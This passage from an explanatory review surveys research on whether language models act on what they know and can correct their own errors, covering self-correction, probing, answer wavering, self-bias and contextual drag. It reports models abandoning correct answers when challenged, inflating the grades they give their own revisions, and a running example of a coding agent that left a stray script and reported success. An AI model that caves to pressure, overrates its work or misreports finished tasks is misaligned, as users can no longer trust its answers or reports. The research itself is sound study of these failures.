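Some corrections describe a tendency, such as "you keep getting dates wrong". In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) tested whether information of this kind changes what models do. Sixteen models first answered questions in eight subject areas, and a model's weak areas were those where its accuracy was below its own median. The models then worked on 597 two-part tasks in which they could answer, use a tool or hand part of the task over. Wang counted a "confident failure" when a model handled a part in one of its weak areas by itself and got it wrong.

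| What the model received | Confident failures in weak areas |
|---|---|
| No information about its weak areas | 60.0% |
| Its own scores | 60.5% |
| Its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| An external program that used the scores to route parts elsewhere | 14.3% |

Showing the models their scores made no difference. Adding an instruction helped somewhat, which suggests that telling a model to "check every date against the calendar" would help more than telling it "you are bad at dates".

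The drop to 14.3% overstates the benefit, because a part that the external program takes away from the model can't count as a confident failure, even if the recipient also gets it wrong. Nearly 39% of these transfers were unnecessary, because the model would not have failed. Wang also calculated that if the recipient were right only about half the time, the whole system's success rate would rise from 37.3% to 47.5%, which is a fairer estimate of the benefit. This result still favours leaving the decision to a program over informing the model, as do external checks on an agent's work.

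Most of the sixteen models are open, and the only frontier proprietary one is Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. Newer models may make better use of their scores.

### What a probe can show

All these studies infer knowledge from what a model writes. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for it inside the model with a linear probe, a simple classifier like the one Yang and Jia used to study retraction. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard, such as a dangerous combination of drugs. The model's replies caught 65 of the hazards, or 45.1%. A probe trained on the model's internal state separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

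AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hazard a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The 45.1% is the model's sensitivity, the share of hazards it caught. Unlike AUROC, sensitivity depends on the cutoff score for classifying a case as a hazard.

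Suppose a classifier scores four hazards at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and every harmless case below 0.5. Its AUROC is 100%. If it raises the alarm only above 0.75, its sensitivity is 50%. Subtracting sensitivity from AUROC would suggest a 50-point gap between knowing and doing, but the difference comes only from the high threshold.

Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified about 96% of the cases correctly and the model's replies about 70%, a gap of 26 points. That gap is probably still too large, because the software that checked the replies searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list of phrases, the replies caught 72.9% of the hazards.

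Much of the probe's signal may also have come from the wording of the cases rather than their medical content. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, but 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished the doctor's cases from the real messages would have an AUROC of about 83%. The probe also reached 96% at the first of the model's 28 layers, before the model had done much processing.

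Even a sound probe shows only that information is present in the network. Researchers train the probe to predict the correct labels, and it will use any pattern that helps, even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. Researchers can test whether the network uses the pattern by changing it and checking whether the output changes too.

Basu and colleagues tried several ways of correcting a model's verdicts by altering its internal activations, with little success. Amplifying the top 20 of 3,695 internal features associated with hazards did not change the model's verdict on any hazard. Their best method corrected 19 of the 79 hazards the model had missed and made it miss 4 of the 65 it had caught, but only at high strength. At a lower strength it corrected five and made the model miss five, and altering the activations in a random direction did about as well. Yang and Jia had much more success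 changing how often models retracted answers, so some patterns that a probe can read do affect behaviour, but researchers have to establish this separately for each pattern.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, navigate a small maze to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Editing the model's internal state gave them only limited control over its next move. When they replaced its written reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, its move followed the replacement.

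The researchers also estimated how much the model lost by not making the best move given its beliefs, as indicated by the probes. This loss averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The probes located the model's position less precisely after reasoning than before, so the improvement did not come from a clearer picture of the maze. The loss figures are rough because the researchers had to infer from the model's moves how much it valued each position. The inferred values predicted 45% of new moves after reasoning and 29% before it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

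### Why the two come apart

One explanation is that models learn to state a rule and to follow it from different training examples. Textbooks explain UCB, but they contain few records of anybody applying it press by press. Schmied and colleagues have some evidence that the two skills can be learned separately. They trained the smallest Gemma 2 on records of UCB's presses with no reasoning attached, and it learned to play about as well as UCB. *Principled Under Pressure* also fits this explanation, since it concludes that post-training determines whether a model acts on its own moral judgement.

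Another possibility is that the model works out the right action but a habitual response overrides it. In the bandit games, the smallest Gemma 2 model chose whichever button appeared most often in its context up to 96% of the time, even when that button gave low rewards. The 27B model did this only 14% of the time, but still favoured buttons that had already given high rewards. Habit can also explain opposite failures in different models. The Gemini models in *DelegationBench* mostly went ahead without asking, whereas the cautious models in the oncology study asked for information they didn't need.

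Or the model may have recited the knowledge without understanding it. The prompt told Gemma to write out a well-known algorithm, and Gemma said green had the highest score right after giving other buttons infinite scores, which doesn't suggest much understanding. But it also applied the formula to new numbers and usually gave the right button the highest score, which takes more than recitation. Recitation better explains the oncology results, where listing the standard treatments was enough to count as knowing them.

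Habit seems the best explanation for the bandit results, because Gemma played well once it had tried every button and could no longer favor familiar buttons over untried ones. Habit is compatible with the first explanation, since habits also come from training. A direct test would be to show Gemma its own table of scores in a fresh context and ask which button had the highest score. If it answered correctly but still pressed the wrong button during play, recitation could not be the explanation. Schmied and colleagues don't report such a test.

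The size of the gap in current frontier models is also unclear. The cleanest measurement used Gemma 2, which dates from 2024, and none of the 2026 studies repeated it on a newer model. The studies that used recent models defined knowing more loosely.

Recent models usually reason before they act, which should help. In games with ten buttons, the Gemma models tried only about a quarter of the buttons without reasoning, while the two larger ones tried 65% with it. But reasoning can also come too late to affect the action. Okcu and colleagues interrupted their model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. Its preference typically settled about halfway through. When the text announced a choice, the preference had almost always settled already, typically about 500 tokens earlier. An agent could therefore restate a user's rule correctly near the end of its reasoning, after it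 had in effect already chosen to do something else.

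## Correcting errors without outside help

An agent that has left `search_test.py` in the folder could still find the mistake itself before the programmer sees it. Many users hope for this and end a request with "check your work", which gives the model no information about whether anything is wrong. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) use the term intrinsic self-correction for when a model reconsiders its answer without a person, a test or another program to tell it whether the answer was right.

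The model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the error and repair it. It can miss an error, but it can also classify a correct answer as wrong and replace it with an incorrect one, so revision can make the model less accurate.

### What revision adds and removes

The effect on accuracy is a matter of bookkeeping:

accuracy after = accuracy before + share changed from wrong to right − share changed from right to wrong

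In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions, then review and revise their answers. Four of their results show how much the terms can vary. All figures are percentages of the questions in the test.

| Model and test | Right before | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 12.75 | 13.25 | 34.5 |
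| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 65.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 85.1 |

BBEH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, HLE ("Humanity's Last Exam") consists of expert-level questions, and SAT is a type of logic puzzle.

When Haiku revised its 400 BBEH answers, it corrected 51 and made 53 right ones wrong, so its score hardly moved. On HLE its score went up, but it changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 22 others. That looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes.

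The same bookkeeping shows why revision is riskier for a model that is usually right. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at the start, *f* the fraction of wrong answers that revision fixes and *b* the fraction of right answers that it breaks. Accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*, so it rises only if

*f* / *b* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

Self-correction improves the accuracy of a model that starts at 50% if the model fixes a larger share of its wrong answers than it breaks of its right ones. At 90% starting accuracy, the share fixed has to be more than nine times the share broken, and at 95% more than nineteen times. Gemini 3 Pro improved on BBEH because it fixed a quarter of its wrong answers and broke only 3.5% of its right ones.

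### How the early gains disappeared

Early work was optimistic. In *Self-Refine* (2023), a single model wrote an answer, then repeatedly commented on it and rewrote it, with no extra training. In the paper's examples, a chatbot's reply became more engaging and a piece of code became more efficient.

Huang and colleagues found that some of the most impressive gains, reported by other groups, depended on an answer key. The experimenters had used the true answers to decide when to stop, so the model revised only answers that were wrong. This sets the right-to-wrong share to zero, and accuracy cannot fall. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with the key and then without it, allowing up to two rounds of revision:

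| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the key | Revised without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

A model could achieve the gain on common-sense questions with very little reasoning. Each question has five options, so a program that guessed among the remaining four would fix half of GPT-3.5's mistakes in two tries, raising the score from 75.8% to 87.9%.

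Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems. It changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Results were worse on the common-sense questions because the wrong options tend to look relevant, and a request to review an answer may push the model towards one of them. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4 Turbo and three on Llama 2, and accuracy fell every time.

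Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of *Self-Refine*'s results. The task was to write a text that used every concept in a list. Revision had raised the success rate from 44% to 67%, but the revision prompts explained the requirement better than the original prompt did. When they put the fuller explanation in the original prompt, the model succeeded 81.8% of the time on the first attempt, and revision then reduced that to 75.1%.

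*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and found both problems in many papers. It concluded that no major study had shown, under fair conditions, that models could use their own feedback to improve their answers on general tasks. Models could generally use reliable feedback, but they had trouble producing it.

The survey allowed for exceptions where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check the list one name at a time. In Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, the model can check an answer by doing the arithmetic.

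### Where revision does help

The 2026 results support those exceptions and show that they apply more widely than the survey suggested. In a SAT puzzle, a model must make each variable true or false so that every condition on a list holds. For example, the conditions might be "A or B", "not A, or C" and "not B, or not C". Setting A and C to true and B to false satisfies all three. Finding such a combination can be very hard when there are many variables, but checking one only requires testing each condition in turn.

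All five models improved on SAT, and revision removed about 66% of their errors on average. Revision turned a correct solution into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the puzzles, compared with up to 13.25% on BBEH and HLE. A correct solution passes every check on the list, which gives the model good reason to keep it.

Stav and colleagues then had two other models rate each of the 23 kinds of task in BBEH on how easy it was to check and how much reasoning it required. Average gains were larger for tasks that were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65) and for tasks that needed more reasoning (0.54). Revision raised scores by 16.2 percentage points on logic-grid puzzles but lowered them by 4.3 points on film recommendations and 3.4 on a sarcasm task.

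The same models did well on some tasks and badly on others, which is good evidence that ease of checking matters. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from revision itself. The first SAT prompt only asked for an assignment that satisfied all the clauses, while the review prompt told the model to be a strict verifier and go through the clauses one by one. Stav and colleagues took care not to add information about the task, but a method for checking can also help, and the model might have done better at the start if the first prompt had included that method.

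Revision also requires extra calls to the model, which could be used for fresh attempts instead. Huang and colleagues compared fresh attempts with a method related to revision, called debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per problem, debate scored 83.0% on school mathematics, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with voting.

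Revision can go wrong in a different way when there is no clear right answer. In Codenames, a word game in which one player gives a single clue for several words, Claude Haiku 4.5 treated a request to reconsider its clues as a request for new ones. It changed 98.7% of them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

### Noticing is the weakest step

In an early attempt to separate finding an error from correcting it, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) attributed the difficulty to finding it. Their paper, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, reported that models generally struggled to find logical mistakes, even clear-cut ones, but did better on all five reasoning tasks when told where the mistake was. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) adds that models have trouble locating the first error in a student's solution even when they have a correct solution to compare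 it with.

Finding an error means noticing that it exists and locating it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested these two abilities separately on eight open models. They had the models write their reasoning in short, separate steps. When an answer key showed the result was wrong, the model had to name the first bad step. Software then deleted everything from that step onwards, and the model continued from there.

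Depending on the model, this left an error-free beginning in 36–90% of cases, compared with 17–67% when the model had to find its mistake in ordinary continuous text. These figures are approximate because three Claude models judged where the first error really was. An error-free beginning made a correct final answer 2.7 times as likely. So models can often locate their own errors once they know one exists, particularly if the reasoning is divided into convenient pieces.

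When the researchers then took away the answer key, the models flagged 75.7% of wrong answers but also about a quarter of the right ones. Overall, the procedure corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong. By the inequality above, at those rates it helps only a model whose initial accuracy is below about 73%. Samanta and colleagues got better results from the larger models with an improved version in which the model wrote questions about its answer, then answered them without seeing the original answer. They still name self-verification, which here means noticing errors, as the main limit.

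In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong answers to school mathematics problems as wrong, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10%. But when asked to check and correct their work, they fixed similar shares of their wrong answers, 27% and 29% respectively. Haiku probably solved the problems again and sometimes got a different answer without having identified a fault, so the similar rates don't necessarily show that noticing errors matters little.

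A model can therefore repair a wrong answer by luck, but it can't rely on luck to leave right answers unchanged. Li's experiment includes only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure whether a model leaves right ones unchanged, and a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100% for detection.

Repair isn't reliable either. In an experiment from *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini corrected 16.9% of its wrong answers when told they were wrong. Marking the suspicious passages raised this to 19.9%, which the paper describes as close to the result with the true locations. Most of those problems were presumably too hard for the model. The hints also have to be good. In Li's study, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did worse when given their own guesses about where the error was, with Haiku falling from 29% to 13%.

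How often models fail to repair a wrong answer depends heavily on the problem, as it did when they received accurate feedback from outside. These failures leave the score unchanged because the answer was already wrong. Revision does harm when models misjudge which answers are wrong and change correct ones. In the early experiments, the answer key hid this poor judgement.

### Errors in the model's own text

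*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) plants the same error in two places to rule out the possibility that a model fails to correct it because it doesn't know the right answer. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the model continues a reply that already gives 3 as the answer. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a new reply. In the paper's example, the model corrects the error in the user's message but not the one in the reply presented as its own.

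Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reached the right answer 80% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 28% of the time when it was in its own reply, its blind spot would be 65%. The average across 14 open models, none of them reasoning models, was 64.5%. The errors ranged from trivial ones like the sum above to flawed steps in longer mathematical solutions, and included some that language models had actually made.

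Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also reduced it, but by less. "Wait" contains no information about the mistake, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors.

Tsui's explanation is that the training data rarely showed anybody making a mistake and then correcting it. He counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "hold on" in the datasets that developers use to teach models how to reply. The median example contained none in five ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large collections of text written by reasoning models. People who write or rank model replies prefer polished ones, so a model trained on those replies learns that a statement is normally followed by more text that agrees with it. Text that follows "Wait" usually rechecks what came before.

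Consistent with this account, reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and further training on examples of self-correction shrank it in an ordinary model. Tsui also found a pattern in the internal states of two small models that depended on whether an error was in the user's message or the model's own. Shifting the state towards the pattern for a user's message led the models to correct more of their own errors. The word "Wait" barely changed this pattern, so it seems to work in a different way.

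The 64.5% comes from errors that Tsui planted, which a model might not have made itself, so it doesn't show that models overlook two thirds of the mistakes they could fix in normal use. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of these, so they had the knowledge to catch at least that many. Moving an error into a user's message changes who appears to have written it, but it also gives the model a fresh start on the question in a new reply, and the design can't separate the two effects.

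For anyone considering routinely adding "Wait", a more important limit is that every item in the test contained an error. The results therefore don't show how many correct answers the word would lead a model to abandon.

### More rounds of checking

In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked several models 3,270 yes-or-no questions and followed each answer, whether right or wrong, with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Accuracy fell for every model. Llama 3.1 8B overturned 58.8% of its correct answers, and its accuracy dropped from 69.6% to 49.2%. These figures imply that it also changed about two thirds of its wrong answers, so whether it switched depended little on whether it had been right.

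GPT-4o was more selective, overturning 11.3% of its correct answers and, by the same calculation, about 29% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell from 84.1% to 79.2% because it started with far more correct answers than wrong ones.

When the researchers repeated the challenge for ten rounds, GPT-3.5 changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions, which they call answer wavering. They also looked inside a small Llama model, where the balance between the right and wrong answers developed in much the same way after "Are you sure?" as after "You are wrong." The model had apparently learned to treat a neutral question as a complaint, which would make sense if people mostly ask it when they have doubts.

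When the original question was repeated after the challenge, GPT-4o overturned fewer of its correct answers (6.0%) and finished at 83.6%, close to its starting score. Without the repetition, the challenge comes last in the context. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model abandoned a correct answer, the challenge tended to have the most influence on its reply.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers noticed in a few informal trials that a later GPT-4o was less likely to change its answers. The lower rates in the 2026 sycophancy study described earlier are consistent with this, though the tasks were different.

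Extra rounds of revision can also make a model overrate its own work. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) define self-bias as the average difference between the score a model gives its own output and the score the output deserves. They had models translate sentences, grade the translations and revise them for ten rounds. Scores ranged from −25 for the worst possible translation to 0 for a perfect one.

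One Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer are. GPT-4 translated it as being about four rats that had developed diabetes, and scored its translation −11, the same as the human grade. Over two revisions, it changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "added" to "clarified" and then "elaborated", but the translation still said the rats had diabetes. GPT-4 raised its own score to a perfect 0, while the human grade stayed at −11.

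In a sample of 50 translations graded by a person, GPT-4's self-bias grew from 8.1 points to 14.6 over ten rounds of self-correction, and Gemini's grew from 9.6 to 17.6, but the translations did not measurably improve. Pan, one of the researchers, said in the Communications of the ACM article *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that self-bias gets "stronger and stronger" with more rounds.

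Part of that growth comes from the procedure. The system kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, so the model's own scores could only go up. If the scores contain random errors, this rule selects revisions that the model happens to overrate. A loop that runs "until the model is satisfied" will have the same effect.

In both wavering and self-bias, a model's verdict depends too much on the situation and too little on the quality of the answer. A model asked "Are you sure?" can give up a good answer because the question suggests a problem. A model that has just revised a text can overrate a bad revision because the context strongly suggests that the text has improved.

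### What "check your work" can achieve

Suppose a user asks GPT-4o a yes-or-no question, gets an answer and replies only "are you sure?". At the rates Zhang and colleagues measured, if the model changes its answer, there is about a two-in-three chance that the original was right. If it keeps its answer, the chance that the answer is right rises from 84% to about 87%. The user therefore learns very little from a confirmation and should not simply adopt a changed answer. A newer model will probably do better, but the user still needs to know how often it abandons correct answers before drawing any conclusion from a changed answer.

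Asking a model to check its work is more useful when the work has conditions that the model can check one at a time. The programmer could ask her agent to list every file it created during the search-box task and say whether the website needs each one. The answer for `search_test.py` is no. A general request to check leaves the agent to decide what counts as a fault, and it may reread the search code, find no errors and report that nothing is wrong.

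She would do even better to put that condition in the original request, as Huang and colleagues did with the list of concepts. If she does ask for a review afterwards, she should repeat the condition. She could also paste the agent's summary of its work into a new conversation, where the agent would read it as text from a user, without its earlier attempts in the context. But the summary may not mention the leftover script, in which case rereading it won't reveal the script. To find it, the agent has to list the contents of the folder, which is a form of outside help.

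## How mistakes left in the conversation shape later answers

When the programmer asks for the search box, the agent's context contains her one-sentence correction and the full record of the earlier job, in which the agent wrote a throwaway script, left it in the folder and reported success. That record is much longer than the correction and is a detailed example of how work in this project gets done.

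Language models can learn in context because they are good at continuing demonstrations, but this ability also leads them to continue bad examples. Text with several mistakes is likely to contain more, so a model trained to predict text will tend to make more. A rejected answer stays in the context as a pattern to continue, and the user's correction has to outweigh it.

### Errors that lead to more errors

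Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with a simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "apple" is 40 and "chair" is −15, the correct replies are 40 and then 25.

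The researchers scored each turn by whether the total changed by the right amount, so an early mistake doesn't automatically make later turns wrong. A model that wrongly answers 41 for "apple" and then 26 for "chair" has made only one mistake, because the drop of 15 was correct.

Five of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

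If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, it gets through *t* steps without a mistake with probability *p* to the power *t*. The horizon *H* is the length at which this probability drops to some chosen level *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

With *s* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the task length is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. With *p* = 0.98, it is about 34 steps. Doubling the error rate from 1% to 2% roughly halves the length of task the model can finish 50% of the time.

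The formula works only if *p* stays the same and the model never repairs a mistake. If *p* changes, the chance of a run without mistakes is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ, and no single value of *p* gives the horizon. The formula also covers only the steps up to the first mistake, so it leaves out the steps where earlier errors begin to matter. Suppose two agents make mistakes at 1% of steps until their first one. After that, one agent's rate stays at 1% and the other's rises to 10%. Both have a horizon of 69 steps, but over 100 steps the first averages one mistake and the second more than four.

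In the running-sum task, accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. The cause could have been the longer context or the growing number of errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, made a chosen share of the totals wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower there than at the start even when every earlier total was right, so the longer context caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

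Larger models were more accurate over long histories, but they were no better at handling errors in those histories. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, each with more than 200 billion weights, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a history without mistakes, but became less accurate as the researchers added wrong totals. This makes sense if self-conditioning is a by-product of in-context learning, because larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context.

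Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. In thinking mode, they were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right, which may weaken its tendency to continue the text. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn more or less afresh. The reasoning that the researchers inspected contained no references to earlier answers.

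Other measures helped less than this training. Models without it were still affected by their earlier errors when prompted to work step by step. Asking the Gemma models to recheck the total at every turn helped at first, but the checks soon filled the context window. Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns worked better, and the fewer turns it saw, the longer it stayed accurate. This works for a running sum because the model needs only the latest total and the next word, but a coding agent that kept only its last few steps would lose the user's instructions.

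Sinha and colleagues also looked for this pattern in more realistic tasks. They read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and counted the runs in which the agent seemed to repeat or build on its own mistakes. They estimate that this happened in 48% of failures in ALFWorld (a simulated household), 33% in WebShop (an online shopping test) and 20% in GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants). Repetition is evidently common, but the notes don't show whether the earlier errors caused the later ones.

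### A failed solution in the context

Users more often reject a whole piece of work than a single number. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem and one or two failed solutions, and told them to check each solution step by step before writing a new one. They compared the results with the same models' scores when the prompt contained only the problem.

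The researchers tested 11 models on eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics, two sets of multiple-choice questions, a test of reasoning about code, and the Game of 24. The drafts came from the three open models that did best on each task. The researchers used only problems that these three models solved only some of the time, so the drafts were plausible and the problems were neither too easy nor too hard.

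Wrong drafts typically lowered scores by 10–20 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 58.6% to 20.5% on problems from the 2025 HMMT, a mathematics tournament for school students. Adding more wrong drafts generally lowered scores further. Correct drafts usually raised scores, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drop. With one correct draft, GPT-OSS-20B scored 76.8% on the HMMT problems.

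A failed attempt biases new answers towards similar errors, an effect Cheng and colleagues call contextual drag. The effect was much weaker in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Given one wrong draft, GPT-5 lost at most about six points on any of the four mathematics sets, and Gemini lost at most about four.

This may make the stronger models look better than they are. The researchers chose problems that were hard for open models, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro solved between 77% and 99% of them without a draft. The two models were also checking the work of weaker models, not their own. The researchers tested them only on mathematics because of the cost. Half of the scores listed for Gemini 3 Pro are identical to those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so there may be a copying error.

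In the Game of 24, researchers could measure how closely a new answer resembled the failed draft because each solution is an arithmetic expression. The expression can be drawn as a tree with numbers at the tips and an operation at each fork. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other, where each change adds, removes or relabels one number or operation.

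Suppose the numbers are 4, 4, 10 and 10, and the failed draft is (10 × 4) − (10 + 4), which makes 26. If the model only changes the plus sign to a minus, it gets (10 × 4) − (10 − 4), which makes 34 and is also wrong. A correct solution, (10 × 10 − 4) ÷ 4 = 24, has a different structure and takes several changes to reach from the draft.

The models' answers were closer to a failed draft when that draft was in the context than when it wasn't. The prompt allowed the models to reuse sound ideas from the draft, but removing that permission made little difference. A model can thus abandon a rejected answer but keep most of the approach that produced it.

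Mistakes left in the conversation can make answers worse over several rounds of revision. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own solutions, its accuracy gradually fell. By contrast, a majority vote among separate attempts became more accurate as the number of attempts grew.

### Knowing that the draft is wrong

If a model copied a draft's mistakes because it hadn't noticed them, it should recover once it knows the draft is wrong. Cheng and colleagues tested this in two ways. They added repeated warnings to the prompt, in capital letters, that the draft was incorrect and that the model must not copy its answer. They also picked out the original runs in which the model had itself judged the draft to be wrong. The scores below, in per cent, are for the 2025 HMMT problems with one wrong draft.

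| Model | No draft | Unlabelled draft | Draft labelled wrong | Model judged it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 27.1 | 33.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 |
| Nemotron 7B | 63.1 | 54.2 | 59.2 | 72.1 |
| Nemotron 32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 77.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.3 | 34.2 | 33.9 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 42.9 | 51.4 |

The label helped four of the six models, but none of them scored as high as it had without a draft. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label than without it, and the same happened on the other three mathematics sets.

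Models seem to do better when they judge the draft themselves. After accounting for a few missing problems, five of the six models scored at least as well as they did without a draft. But these results include only runs in which the model correctly rejected the draft, which probably favours easier problems and better reasoning. Even with that advantage, GPT-OSS-20B scored far lower than it did without a draft. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, five of the six models scored lower after correctly rejecting the draft than they did without one.

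The labelled drafts on GPQA are perhaps the clearest case. The questions are multiple choice, so a label that marks one answer as wrong leaves fewer to choose from and should make the question easier. All six models still scored 1.4 to 14.8 points lower than they did without a draft. On MMLU-Redux, a broader set of multiple-choice questions that depend more on knowledge, the label did help five of the six.

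In the Game of 24, answers stayed closer to the draft's structure even when the prompt had labelled the draft wrong, and generally even when the model itself had rejected it. Telling a model that a draft is incorrect rules out one final answer but leaves the reasoning behind it in the context. An agent's reply of "you're right, that was a mistake" has the same limitation, so the agent can be right to agree and still follow its old attempt closely in the next one.

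### Cleaning up the draft, or learning to ignore it

Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce the draft's influence on the model's answer by having the model process the draft before using it. In one method, the model revised the draft and then solved the problem with the revised version in its context. In the other, it wrote a general plan without seeing the draft, kept only the draft's steps that were correct and fitted the plan, and worked from those.

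Filtering was usually more reliable than revision. On GPQA, Nemotron 32B scored 49.4% with the raw draft, 48.2% with the revised one and 68.5% with the filtered one, slightly above its 66.8% without any draft. But GPT-OSS-20B did better with revision on the HMMT problems, and neither method brought every model back to its no-draft score on every task. A likely weakness of revision is that the model has to read the bad draft to revise it.

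Both methods at least double the computation. If a user already knows a draft is wrong, leaving it out of the conversation takes no extra computation and often works as well.

The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B to ignore incorrect drafts. They built 80,000 examples. In half of them, the draft is correct and the model reuses it. In the rest, the model finds an error in the draft and then solves the problem as if it had never seen the draft. This training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME problems with a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6%. Before the training, it scored 51.9% without a draft. Scores on the other three mathematics sets rose by only two to seven points.

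The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts. Given one, it scored 22–28 points lower than before training, falling from 76.8% to 49.1% on the HMMT problems. That trade-off would be bad for a user who corrects one detail in a long and otherwise sound piece of work.

### Why reasoning helped in one study and not the other

The two studies seem to contradict each other. In the running-sum task, reasoning prevented Qwen3 models' earlier errors from affecting their later answers. But Qwen3 32B, even with reasoning, scored about 13 points lower on the HMMT problems and 23 points lower on GPQA when its context contained one wrong draft.

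The earlier errors in the running-sum task were bare numbers. The words and the dictionary were still in the context, so a model could work out its answer without using the earlier totals, and the models' reasoning suggests that they did. Cheng and colleagues instead gave their models a full worked solution as a draft and told them to check it. Removing that instruction did not restore the models' scores, but the prompt still presented the draft as something to consider.

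The problems also differed in difficulty. Any of these models can add two numbers, but on a competition problem, a model may have no better approach than the one in the draft.

So reasoning probably protects a model when it can do the task without referring to its earlier answers. A user who writes "that's wrong, fix it" directs the model back to the failed attempt, which is much closer to the contextual-drag experiment. Neither study tested a hard problem where the failed attempt stays in the conversation but the model isn't asked to use it, as happens when a user moves on to a new task.

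### Early guesses and repeated strategies

A model can also put a wrong answer into the context before the user has finished explaining the task. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. One example asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The user mentions the melting last, so a model that answers as soon as it has the other numbers will say three hours. It then has to abandon that answer to reach the correct one, five hours.

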